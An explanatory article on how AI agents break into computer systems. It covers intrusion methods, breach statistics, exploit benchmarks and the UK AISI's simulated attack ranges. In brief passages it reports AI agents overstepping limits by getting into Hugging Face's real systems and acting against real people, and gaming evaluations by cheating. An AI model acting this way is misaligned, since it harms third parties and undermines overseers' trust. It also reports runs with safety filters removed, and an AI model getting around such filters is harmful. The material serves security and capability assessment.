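# Can an AI system break into other accounts and systems? The part played by software flaws, stolen credentials and deception

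## What breaking in means, and the three ways it is done

Unauthorised access is the use of an account, a system or data without the permission of whoever controls it. Most countries treat it as a crime. Intruders may want money, secrets or free computing power. Until recently they were people, sometimes using programs that repeated one trick against thousands of machines. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Whether an agent can break in has been a practical question since at least July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

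There are three broad ways to break in: exploiting a software flaw, logging in with someone else's credential, and deceiving a person into giving access. A credential is whatever proves identity to a system, such as a password, an access token, a key, or the session cookie that keeps a browser logged in. Intruders often combine these methods, for example by getting a password through a deceptive phone call or using a software flaw to steal a file of passwords. The methods are still worth treating separately because they require different defences and an agent would need different abilities to carry them out.

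### Proving identity and having permission

Systems control access with two separate checks. Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation determines what that person may do. When a customer logs in to a bank's website with her password, the site authenticates her. When she then opens a statement, the site's code should check that the account is hers before it sends the page. If the programmer forgot this second check, she could log in as herself and read any other customer's statement by requesting a different account number.

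Specialists rate this kind of mistake as very serious. OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks "broken access control" first among its ten most critical risks for web applications, and authentication failures seventh. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* explains broken access control as a failure to enforce users' permissions properly. Missing authorisation rose from ninth to fourth in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a ranking by MITRE, the non-profit organisation that catalogues such weaknesses for the US government. But a high rank is only a rough guide to what intruders do. MITRE also shows how many of the flaws behind each entry appear in the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and for missing authorisation the number is zero.

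### One intrusion from start to finish

Most intrusions take several steps. Suppose a furniture wholesaler with two hundred staff has a file-sharing server that customers reach over the internet. Nobody has installed the latest security fix, and an intruder uses the unpatched flaw to run commands on the server. This first foothold is called initial access. The intruder can't do much with it yet, because the commands run under a restricted account that can read the product catalogues and little else.

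The intruder finds a maintenance script in which a technician once typed the administrator's password, and uses it to take full control of the server. This is called privilege escalation. The technician used the same password on the machines in the accounts department, so the intruder can log in there too. This is lateral movement, the use of one compromised machine or account to reach others. In the accounting system, the intruder copies the customer list and then changes a timber supplier's bank details, so that next month's payment goes to the wrong account. No alarm sounds, because after the first step the intruder looks like an ordinary logged-in user.

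The wholesaler could have stopped this at every step. Installing the fix would have kept the intruder out of the server. If the script hadn't contained a password, the intruder would have been stuck in the restricted account, and using different passwords on different machines would have confined the damage to one server. Phoning the supplier before changing its bank details would have saved the money, although not the customer list. An intruder who already has an accountant's password can also start partway through, without breaking into the server. So when someone says an agent "hacked" something, it matters which steps the agent carried out itself and which ones somebody else did for it.

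Human criminals already divide the steps of an attack among specialists. Initial access brokers package stolen credentials and sell them to ransomware gangs (criminals who lock up a victim's files and demand payment), according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time between a first break-in and the handover to another group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the year's investigations by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant. The groups that get in first now often install their customers' tools during the break-in. Detection takes much longer, a median of 14 days.

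### Flaws in software

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain access or control. Programmers have made the same few mistakes for decades, and many of them involve letting data from outside act as more than data.

Memory errors are the most technical of these. A program reads or writes beyond the space reserved for a piece of data, or keeps using memory it has already released, and an attacker can sometimes use this to run code. The standard remedy is a language that checks memory use automatically, with strict bounds checks wherever older code has to stay. Using released memory, an error called "use after free", ranks eighth on MITRE's list, which draws on 39,080 reported flaws according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

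An injection flaw occurs when a program pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, so that part of the text runs as a command. Attackers can exploit it without knowing anything about the program's memory. The command is a database query in SQL injection, and a template for building a website's pages in template injection. Programmers can prevent both by passing visitors' text separately from the command, never building a query or template out of it. SQL injection is second on MITRE's list, just below cross-site scripting, a similar mistake in which a web page includes an attacker's text and another visitor's browser runs it as code.

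In server-side request forgery, the programmer lets a visitor choose any address for the server to fetch, so an outsider can use the server to reach internal systems. The remedy is a short list of permitted destinations and network rules that block the server from reaching anything else. Programs also often save a working object as a string of bytes and rebuild it later. In unsafe deserialisation, the programmer lets the program rebuild an object from bytes that an outsider could have altered, and the rebuilding can run code. The remedy is to use a plain format that carries only values, or to check a digital signature before rebuilding anything.

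Broken or missing authentication means that the programmer left a function with no login check, or with one that does not work. The remedy is to put one well-tested check in front of every function and refuse access by default. Misconfiguration can make even sound software insecure. It is usually the installer's mistake, such as leaving a factory password in place or a storage folder open to the public. The standard remedy is secure default settings, along with automatic checks that nobody has loosened them.

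Large, expensive products contain such mistakes too. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the flaws that investigators saw most often in 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which hold a company's financial records, business data or internal documents. The SAP flaw was a faulty permission check that let anyone upload files without logging in. The Oracle flaw was in authentication and let a stranger run code over the network.

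When an attacker uses a flaw matters as much as the type of flaw. A known vulnerability is a publicly reported flaw, usually with a fix that some systems have not installed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about when an attacker uses it, so no fix exists. A flaw can start as a zero-day and later become a known vulnerability. Mandiant saw evidence that at least four groups probably used the SAP flaw as a zero-day in early 2025. SAP issued a fix in April, and six more groups then attacked the systems that still lacked it.

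Attackers can start using a flaw before a fix comes out and go on using it for years. Kutscher estimates that, on average, they first exploit a flaw seven days before its fix is released. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, examined 991 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that had shown some attack activity over the past twelve months. Nearly half came under attack almost every day, and 80% of those dated from before 2024.

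Organisations are falling behind in fixing known flaws. Verizon found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws present in their systems in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete fix had risen from 32 days to 43. A week after detection, 60% to 70% of the flaws were still open, regardless of the year or how well-run the organisation was. To take advantage of this, an agent would only need to recognise an unfixed system and use a method that others have already published, which is much easier than finding a zero-day.

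### Credentials that get away

People reuse passwords, so a break-in at one shop gives attackers access to accounts at another. Descope, a company that sells login software, cites Verizon data showing that in the median organisation fewer than 1% of passwords failed the complexity rules, while 4% of users had a password that already appeared in stolen collections. Rules requiring capital letters and digits have largely succeeded in making passwords complex, but they don't protect a password that has already been stolen.

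Password-stealing malware, or "infostealers", adds to these collections. It copies saved passwords and session cookies from an infected computer and sends them to its operator. Descope reports that 73% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data had suffered an infostealer infection or some other credential leak within the year. For half of those, the leak came within the 95 days before the ransomware. This suggests, but does not prove, that the gangs used the leaked passwords. Leaks are also common among companies that ransomware gangs do not attack, and small organisations had a median of seven in the year.

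Programs have credentials too, and developers leave them in code. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such leaks, has the largest count. It found 28,649,024 new secrets (passwords, certificates and the keys with which one program logs in to another) in code that developers published in 2025 on GitHub, the world's biggest code-hosting site. That is 34% more than were added in 2024. Many owners never withdraw a leaked key, because doing so can break whatever depends on it. Of the secrets that worked when the company found them in 2022, 64% still work.

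Not all of the 28.6 million secrets would be useful to an intruder. GitGuardian acknowledges that many working secrets unlock little of value, and it has no automatic way to test whether 46% of the critical ones work. But secrets also leak outside public code. Around 32% of internal code collections contained at least one secret, against under 6% of public ones, and 28% of leaks happened entirely outside code, for example in workplace chat and other collaboration tools. An intruder who gets onto one developer's machine may therefore find credentials for a dozen other systems. GitGuardian examined the machines compromised by Shai-Hulud 2, a supply-chain attack, which harms its targets through software or services that they trust and install. It found more than ten secrets on 44% of those machines, and language models can cheaply do the patient reading needed to find them.

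Attackers can also take over a session after the user has logged in. After a login, a website gives the browser a cookie so that the user does not have to type the password on every page, and anyone who copies the cookie can take over the session. Access tokens do a similar job between programs. Verizon describes a campaign in which attackers stole the tokens that connected Salesloft Drift, a sales application, to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to take those customers' data. The customers had made no mistake at the moment of the attack, but they had trusted a supplier with long-lasting access to their accounts.

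Multi-factor authentication, or MFA, requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone or a tap in an app, so a stolen password is not enough by itself. Many organisations still don't use it everywhere. Verizon reports that 37% had at least one administrator account without it on a rented cloud platform, and Sophos (2026), a security company, found it missing in 59% of the cases it investigated. A well-known way around ordinary MFA is a fake login page that collects the code together with the password and passes both to the genuine site before the code expires.

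Phishing-resistant login removes that weakness. The most common form is a passkey, a cryptographic key on the user's device that the browser will use only at the web address where the user registered it, so the user cannot give it away on a fake site at another address. But many organisations have only partly switched to passkeys. Descope cites an industry survey in which 57% of the organisations that had introduced them still used passwords or other phishable methods as their main way of signing in. No login method helps once malware has copied the session cookie, or when a software flaw lets an attacker bypass the login. An unattended program that connects with an access token also cannot confirm its identity on a phone, as a person can.

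### Deceiving people

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into giving access or approving something harmful. Verizon distinguishes phishing, its best-known form, from pretexting. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits for the victim to click a link or type a password. In pretexting, the attacker invents a situation and talks the victim through it live, by phone or in an exchange of messages, answering doubts as they come up. The distinction is useful for thinking about agents because programs could send phishing messages long before language models existed, but pretexting requires the ability to hold a conversation.

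Live deception, in which the attacker talks to the victim, is becoming more common. Mandiant describes a group that rang company help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and changed MFA settings. A sympathetic help-desk worker can let an attacker past a strong login in a few minutes, because help desks have to be able to restore access for employees who have really lost their phones. Another group telephoned staff and persuaded them to approve a doctored version of a legitimate business application, which then had permission to read the company's data. That group didn't bypass any security check, because the employees had the authority to approve the application.

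Simulated attacks provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Verizon found that their median success rate was 40% higher, in relative terms, by voice and text message than by email, but the comparison includes only 35 campaigns outside email. The standard defences are procedures, such as having the help desk call back on a number it already holds or requiring a second employee to approve a payment.

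### How ordinary breaches begin

Software flaws are the most common way in, according to two large annual studies. Verizon attributes the first step of 31% of breaches to them, up from 20% a year earlier, and Mandiant's figure is 32%. The studies differ on the other ways in, and the results vary more when the type of target changes. In Mandiant's separate figures for attacks on cloud services, reported by the trade news site SecurityWeek, software flaws account for a very small share.

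| Cases | Software flaws | Stolen credentials | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, breaches from late 2024 to late 2025 | 31% | 13% | phishing 16%, pretexting 6% |
| Mandiant, investigations in 2025 | 32% | 9% | voice phishing 11%, email phishing 6% |
| Mandiant's cloud cases, from SecurityWeek | 6% | 16% | voice phishing 23%, email phishing 15% |

The reports disagree partly because they cover different cases. Mandiant includes only attacks that it investigated itself and where it could work out how the intruder got in. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigators. The mix of cases matters a great deal, because software flaws began 42% of breaches in retail but only 22% in finance and insurance, where phishing began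 20% and stolen credentials 15%. Verizon also began to gather more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, which may have raised the share of software flaws somewhat, since attackers in such a campaign often use a single flaw against hundreds of victims.

The remaining differences come from how the reports classify cases. Mandiant puts 10% of its cases in a separate category for intruders who used a foothold that another group had already made, however that group got in. Verizon's figure for stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, partly because it counted pretexting separately for the first time this year. Under the old method, the figure would have been 16%. Sophos (2026) instead combines phishing, password guessing and other credential theft as attacks on identity, and finds that these dominate.

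The most important distinction is between how a breach starts and how it proceeds. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, more than any other method, but as the first step in only 13%. The invented wholesaler's breach would count toward the 39% but not the 13%, because the intruder got in through a software flaw and then used a password to do all the real damage.

Hardly any of these figures measure what AI agents can do. Verizon's data, as Help Net Security points out, predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws, and attackers were able to exploit so many flaws because fixes were slow. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Malicious users were certainly turning to AI, though. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Verizon data on 793 it caught between March 2025 and February 2026, and phishing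 made up 44% of the break-in techniques they sought help with. Yet phishing's share of actual breaches barely changed. That may mean that better-written emails do not fool many more employees, or that the extra victims were private individuals, whom Verizon does not count. Investigators can also tell what an intruder did more easily than who or what the intruder was, which is one reason researchers set up honeypots, decoy systems with no legitimate users.

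## Benchmarks that ask an agent to exploit one software flaw

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common way of scoring them. Several research groups have built benchmarks in which an agent gets one piece of vulnerable software and an hour or two to attack it. Nearly all the flaws are real flaws that the software's makers have since fixed, and the attacks take place on sealed test machines. In the furniture wholesaler's break-in, these benchmarks would cover the attack on the unpatched file server but not the steps that followed.

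### Finding a flaw, crashing the program and taking control

A flaw is of little use to an intruder until someone has found it, reproduced it by writing an input that makes the program misbehave (usually by crashing), and turned that misbehaviour into an exploit. A crash alone gains an intruder very little, because the program stops and its owner restarts it. To go further with a memory error, the attacker has to work out what the program's memory contains when the error occurs, then gradually gain control despite the operating system's protections.

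Researchers can check crashes and exploits automatically. For a crash, they run the agent's input on the versions of the program from just before and just after the flaw was fixed. If only the older version crashes, the agent has reproduced the right flaw. Both versions contain sanitizers, extra code that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. For an exploit, researchers hide a random string, called a flag, where it can be read only by breaking the program's security, and the agent has to submit it. Finding a flaw is harder to score because an agent may well find a real one that isn't on the researchers' list.

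### GPT-4 and the public description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) first drew attention to this question. It reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities (87%). This small set consisted mostly of flaws in web applications. The agent had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one to work. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time. The researchers judged success by hand. GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none of the flaws.

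The agent could also read the published description of each flaw. Without it, the success rate fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw in 15. GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but exploited only one of those five. So the description probably helped the agent carry out the attack as well as find the flaw.

A real attacker can also read the description of a known vulnerability, and most organisations install fixes slowly enough to leave time to exploit the flaw. A zero-day has no such description, so the 87% figure is some evidence about known vulnerabilities but almost none about zero-days.

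### Finding flaws without a hint

Later benchmarks are much larger. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects, nearly all of them memory errors that Google's automated testing service found. In the main task, the agent gets the code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that causes the crash. Human experts need about five hours to do this from a public report. In the 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 17.9% of tasks, and GPT-5 on 22.0% when allowed to reason at length. Other settings give the agent less help or more, from no description to the fix itself. The last setting imitates an attacker who studies a newly released fix to learn what it repairs.

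*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the description of the flaw. Agents got only a project's code, typically more than 600,000 lines, and had to find a flaw, crash the program and write a fix. With a budget of $10 and 90 minutes per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 crashed the program in 67.9% of 920 tasks, but it found and fixed the flaw the researchers had in mind in only 22.2%.

Most of that difference comes from success with other flaws. In 65.9% of tasks, GPT-5.4 crashed the program and wrote a fix that stopped the crash without breaking anything else, but often for a different flaw from the listed one. An intruder can use any flaw that works, so the higher figure is more relevant here. But it counts crashes, many of which an intruder couldn't use to gain access. Models don't seem to get such scores by remembering old bug reports. Shi and colleagues found that Claude Opus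 4.5 did about equally well on flaws published before its training data ended (19.4%) and after (18.8%).

The roughly tenfold difference between this result and GPT-4's 7% doesn't measure how much agents have improved, because the tasks were different. GPT-4 had to exploit its targets, mostly web applications, while GPT-5.4 had to crash programs whose source code it could read. The newer result does show that agents can now find flaws without anyone pointing them out.

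### ExploitGym

In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with a crash and has to turn it into an exploit. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, such as the FFmpeg video software and the OpenSSL encryption library. Another 185 involve V8, the engine that runs web pages' JavaScript in Chrome and Edge, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program may do. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they got into Hugging Face in July 2026.

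The agent gets a lot of help, including the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours to attack a running copy of the target, which it can reset repeatedly. To succeed, it has to run code with rights it should not have and use them to fetch the flag. A second AI agent then reads the record to check whether the first one used the intended flaw. Human experts checked 58 of these verdicts. Of the two judging agents, the one built on GPT-5.5 was right every time, and the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 was right 56 times. Only the Claude judge scored the runs of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers carried out with Anthropic.

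The first four columns of results show exploits with standard protections switched off. For the last column, the researchers reran the solved tasks with the protections on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Total with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
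| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The best model solved 17% of the tasks, about ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs. Mythos Preview solved about 21% of the tasks in each group, and GPT-5.5 about 14%. GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview 12, while no other model solved more than one. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, often because it concluded early that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped trying.

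Counting only the intended flaw understates how often the agents succeeded. Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 tasks, 69 of them through a different flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured it in 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent had come across a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. Occasionally it judged the intended flaw useless and searched the program for another. The other flaws weren't necessarily zero-days, because the programs were old versions and the agent may have known of other published flaws in them.

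More time also helped the best model, Mythos Preview. Given six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks well after the usual two-hour limit, while Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after the first 30 minutes.

With standard protections on, the number of Mythos Preview's successful exploits fell from 157 to 45, or 5% of all the tasks. These protections include placing code and data at unpredictable addresses in memory and, for V8, a sandbox that confines the damage from a flaw. The lower figure is the better guide to how the agent would perform against a well-configured modern system. It may be slightly low, since the researchers did not retry the tasks that an agent had failed without protections.

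All these scores come from models without their usual cyber classifiers, the filters that developers place around a deployed model to block harmful requests. When the researchers switched OpenAI's filters back on and gave GPT-5.5 the standard instructions, the filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent took any action, and in the remaining runs the agent made no progress towards an exploit. The scores in the table therefore apply to an attacker who has an unfiltered model or has found a way around the filters.

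A second benchmark from 2026, ExploitBench, shows that most models still find it much harder to take control of a program than to crash it. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 past flaws in V8 and kept the sandbox on. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on behalf of Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself and sent the records to Lee and Brumley for checking. Every model could trigger the flaws, but with the same set-up only Mythos Preview could run code of its choice, which it did in 21 of the 41 cases.

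The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is much wider here than in ExploitGym. Epoch AI, a research organisation, adds that the gap did not show up at all on several older cyber benchmarks because both models scored close to the maximum. But The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes the runs that gave Mythos Preview its lead as extremely expensive.

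### Web applications and the cost of an exploit

Sanitizers detect memory errors but not faults in permission checks or authentication, such as the SAP and Oracle flaws in Mandiant's investigations. Two benchmarks from 2025 cover these faults, though their published scores come mainly from older models.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 flaws in free web applications, all rated "critical", the highest severity. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading secret files, changing the database or logging in as the administrator, and a program running alongside the application checks the result. Given the public description of each flaw and five attempts at it, the best agents succeeded 13% of the time. Several of the same researchers had worked on the GPT-4 study, which reported 87%, so the difference suggests that scores depend heavily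 on the choice of flaws.

A score can also depend on mistakes in the benchmark. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists the published results for CVE-Bench over time, including those from a July 2025 audit. The auditors estimated the best success rate involving SQL injection at about 57.5% before repairs to the benchmark and about 12.5% afterwards. The later results on the list come from different agents working with different information, so they don't form a trend.

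*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives its tasks dollar values based on bounties, the rewards that many companies pay to outsiders who report flaws. The benchmark contains 40 flaws in 25 real systems, with bounties between $10 and $30,485. Its three tasks are to find a flaw without a hint, exploit a flaw from a full report, and fix a flaw. With three attempts at each, the best agent found 12.5% of the flaws, and a different agent exploited 67.5%. The best score for fixing was 90%.

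OpenAI's o3 model, running in the company's coding agent, was the best at finding flaws. It found five, with bounties totaling $3,720, at an estimated model cost of $123, or about $25 per flaw. The same agent exploited 19 flaws described in reports for $34, or about $1.80 each, so finding a flaw cost roughly fourteen times as much as exploiting one.

These sums assume that the cost figures are totals for all 40 tasks. Zhang and colleagues label them as costs per task, but they are almost certainly totals, because the limits on the researchers' own agents would not have allowed a single task to cost that much. If they were costs per task, the search would have cost $4,920 and lost money. The comparison also leaves out the work of preparing each system, which took people up to tens of hours, and the searches of systems with no flaw to find, which a real bounty hunter would have to pay for.

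Harder targets cost more to attack. GPT-5.5's runs on ExploitGym cost an average of $34.55 each. The whole benchmark cost about $31,000, or around $260 for each of its 120 successes. That is much more than $1.80, but a criminal gang that can use one exploit against many victims could still afford it.

### Zero-days found by AI models

Benchmarks use old flaws because researchers need to know the answer in advance. A more direct test of an agent's ability to find flaws is to have it look for ones that nobody has reported, and CyberGym did this too. Its agents, running on 2025 models, found 34 zero-days in open-source projects, some by accident while trying to reproduce a different flaw. The researchers reported all 34 to the projects' maintainers. By the time the paper was published, maintainers had fixed ten, and four had received an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The 24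 unfixed flaws may still be real, since volunteers maintain many such projects and fixes take time.

Anthropic says that many of the flaws its Mythos Preview model found are ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company also reports that the model wrote a browser exploit combining four flaws and, without human help, an exploit for running code remotely on FreeBSD, another operating system.

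The OpenBSD flaw now has a fix, which is good evidence that it was real. The rest comes only from the developer, which wants people to regard its product as exceptionally capable. Striking examples also can't show what share of a model's reports are correct, which matters a great deal to maintainers because they have to read the wrong ones too. Still, the claims fit the results on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, where researchers outside Anthropic designed the tasks.

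### From a benchmark to a real target

None of these scores is the probability that an agent would get into a particular company's server, partly because researchers choose tasks that they can set up and check. Zhu and colleagues left out every flaw they couldn't reproduce and all commercial software whose code is not public, such as SAP NetWeaver and Microsoft SharePoint. In CVE-Bench and BountyBench, a person had also written a working exploit for each task, so a solution was certain to exist, whereas a real attacker facing a fully updated server can't be sure of that. Some of the flaws in ExploitGym, however, may be impossible to exploit, so a perfect agent might score well below 100%.

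The hints given to agents are a weaker objection to these benchmarks than they were in 2024. For known vulnerabilities, much of the information that agents receive is already public. ExploitGym also supplies an input that triggers the flaw, which public reports often lack. But GPT-5.4 crashed most of the programs in CyberGym-E2E without a hint, and the best agents on ExploitGym often succeeded by exploiting flaws they had not been told about.

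Nobody is defending the target, either, so an agent can crash it, reset it and try again without an administrator noticing the crashes and disconnecting the server. Cheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker may get only one attempt, which makes an exploit that works every time much more useful than one that works occasionally. For one V8 flaw, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits had depended on chance. Lee had once discussed the same plan with another specialist, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

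The absence of defenders matters less than it might seem. An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in widely available software can install a copy, practise on it where no defender can see the failed attempts, and approach the victim only when the exploit works. Many victims are slow to notice even a successful attack. Monitoring is more likely to catch the agent after the exploit, when it has to explore a network that it could not copy in advance.

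The tests could also make agents look weaker than they are. On ExploitGym, each agent had one attempt per task, general-purpose tools and a fixed time limit. The various runs together solved 239 tasks, while the best single model solved 157 within two hours. A patient attacker could run several models and use any exploit that works.

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, found that researchers often test agents in ways that can't be compared. It adds that success on a task doesn't show whether the agent kept to its permitted targets or used a practical amount of time and money. Benchmark scores are therefore better for comparing models on the same tasks than for predicting how often real attacks would succeed. They do show that the best agents can exploit some real flaws without human help, including a few in the Linux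 kernel with standard protections on. Such an exploit can provide initial access or higher privileges on one machine, but moving to other machines takes different skills, which researchers measure on simulated networks.

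## Simulated company networks: the UK AI Security Institute's attack ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks. On a range, an agent has to carry out the later steps of a break-in like the furniture wholesaler's, moving from a first foothold in the network to something valuable. The best-known results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, sometimes before their release.

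### A 32-step attack

AISI's main corporate range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. Its builders included a 32-step attack route that runs from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route.

The agent starts already connected to the network, with instructions to attack. It then works without human help until it finishes or uses up 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Each step is a checkpoint in the attack. The early steps include exploring the network and attacking web applications, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Later steps include stealing credentials, moving between machines and tampering with the system that builds the company's software, and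 the last is copying out data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so an agent that has completed 16 steps has done less than half the work.

The network has no defenders and no defensive software. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) points out that an agent also faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. These conditions are reasonable for a small firm with no security staff, such as the wholesaler, but much too lenient for a bank. As on CVE-Bench and BountyBench, the task is also certain to have a solution.

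### How far the models got

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole route. The table also includes results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI produced with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

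| Model | Results published | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | July–August 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

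Ten attempts per model are too few to show whether the newer Mythos Preview was really better than GPT-5.5. A model that finishes 3 times out of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The general improvement is much clearer, because the average number of steps rose too. A higher token limit would probably raise the scores further, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million.

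Kimi K3 didn't do especially well, but its one complete run matters because anyone can download and run the model. Its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, released it as an open-weight model, so the company can't monitor its users or withdraw it. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The US models in the same comparison ran with their usual safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice in the 41 browser-engine tasks of ExploitBench, while the best models did so in about 20. An agent can evidently cross a badly protected network without being able to write the most difficult exploits.

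The attempts are cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, July 2026) reports that a full-length run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that averaged 11 steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run but completed fewer steps. Ten attempts at the Opus price would cost about $850, so a criminal could afford to use a model that succeeds one time in ten, provided the victim didn't notice the failed attempts.

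AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial site where computers control physical machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

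A complete run is good evidence only if the agent attacked the network as intended. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and in one routine test, described in a later section, agents took action against real people and organisations. Someone therefore has to read the record of a run before counting it as a success.

### The trend in shorter tasks

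AISI has too few ranges to measure how quickly models are improving, so it uses a larger set of shorter tasks. Each task has a self-contained target, and AISI estimates how long a human expert would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in expert time, that it completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Time horizons would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend, and AISI does not yet know whether they mark a new, faster trend.

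The estimate has some support. The doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar figure, 4.2 months, from software tasks that the research non-profit METR uses. But experts made timed attempts at only a little over a third of AISI's tasks, and for the rest AISI relied on experts' guesses of how long they would take.

The tasks are also becoming too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. AISI keeps that limit partly because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The trend is good evidence of rapid improvement on isolated tasks, but an attack on a company requires many such tasks in a row.

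### The arithmetic of long chains

Small failure rates add up over a long attack. Suppose each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single failure ends the run. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then *p*³².

| Success per step | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

On these assumptions, the first version of Mythos Preview, which completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, succeeded at about 96% of steps. The newer version, which completed it in 6 of 10, succeeded at about 98%. A modest improvement in a model's reliability at each step, here about two percentage points, can therefore double how often it completes the whole attack.

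The published averages can be used to check the assumption that every step is equally hard. Under that assumption, Mythos Preview, which finished 3 runs in 10, would have averaged about 18 steps, but it averaged 22. Kimi K3 finished 1 run in 10 and would have averaged 12 steps, but it averaged 17. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which should have meant about 2 complete runs in 10, but it had none. All three agents did better on the early steps than the assumption predicts and then got stuck later, as one would expect if the later steps are harder.

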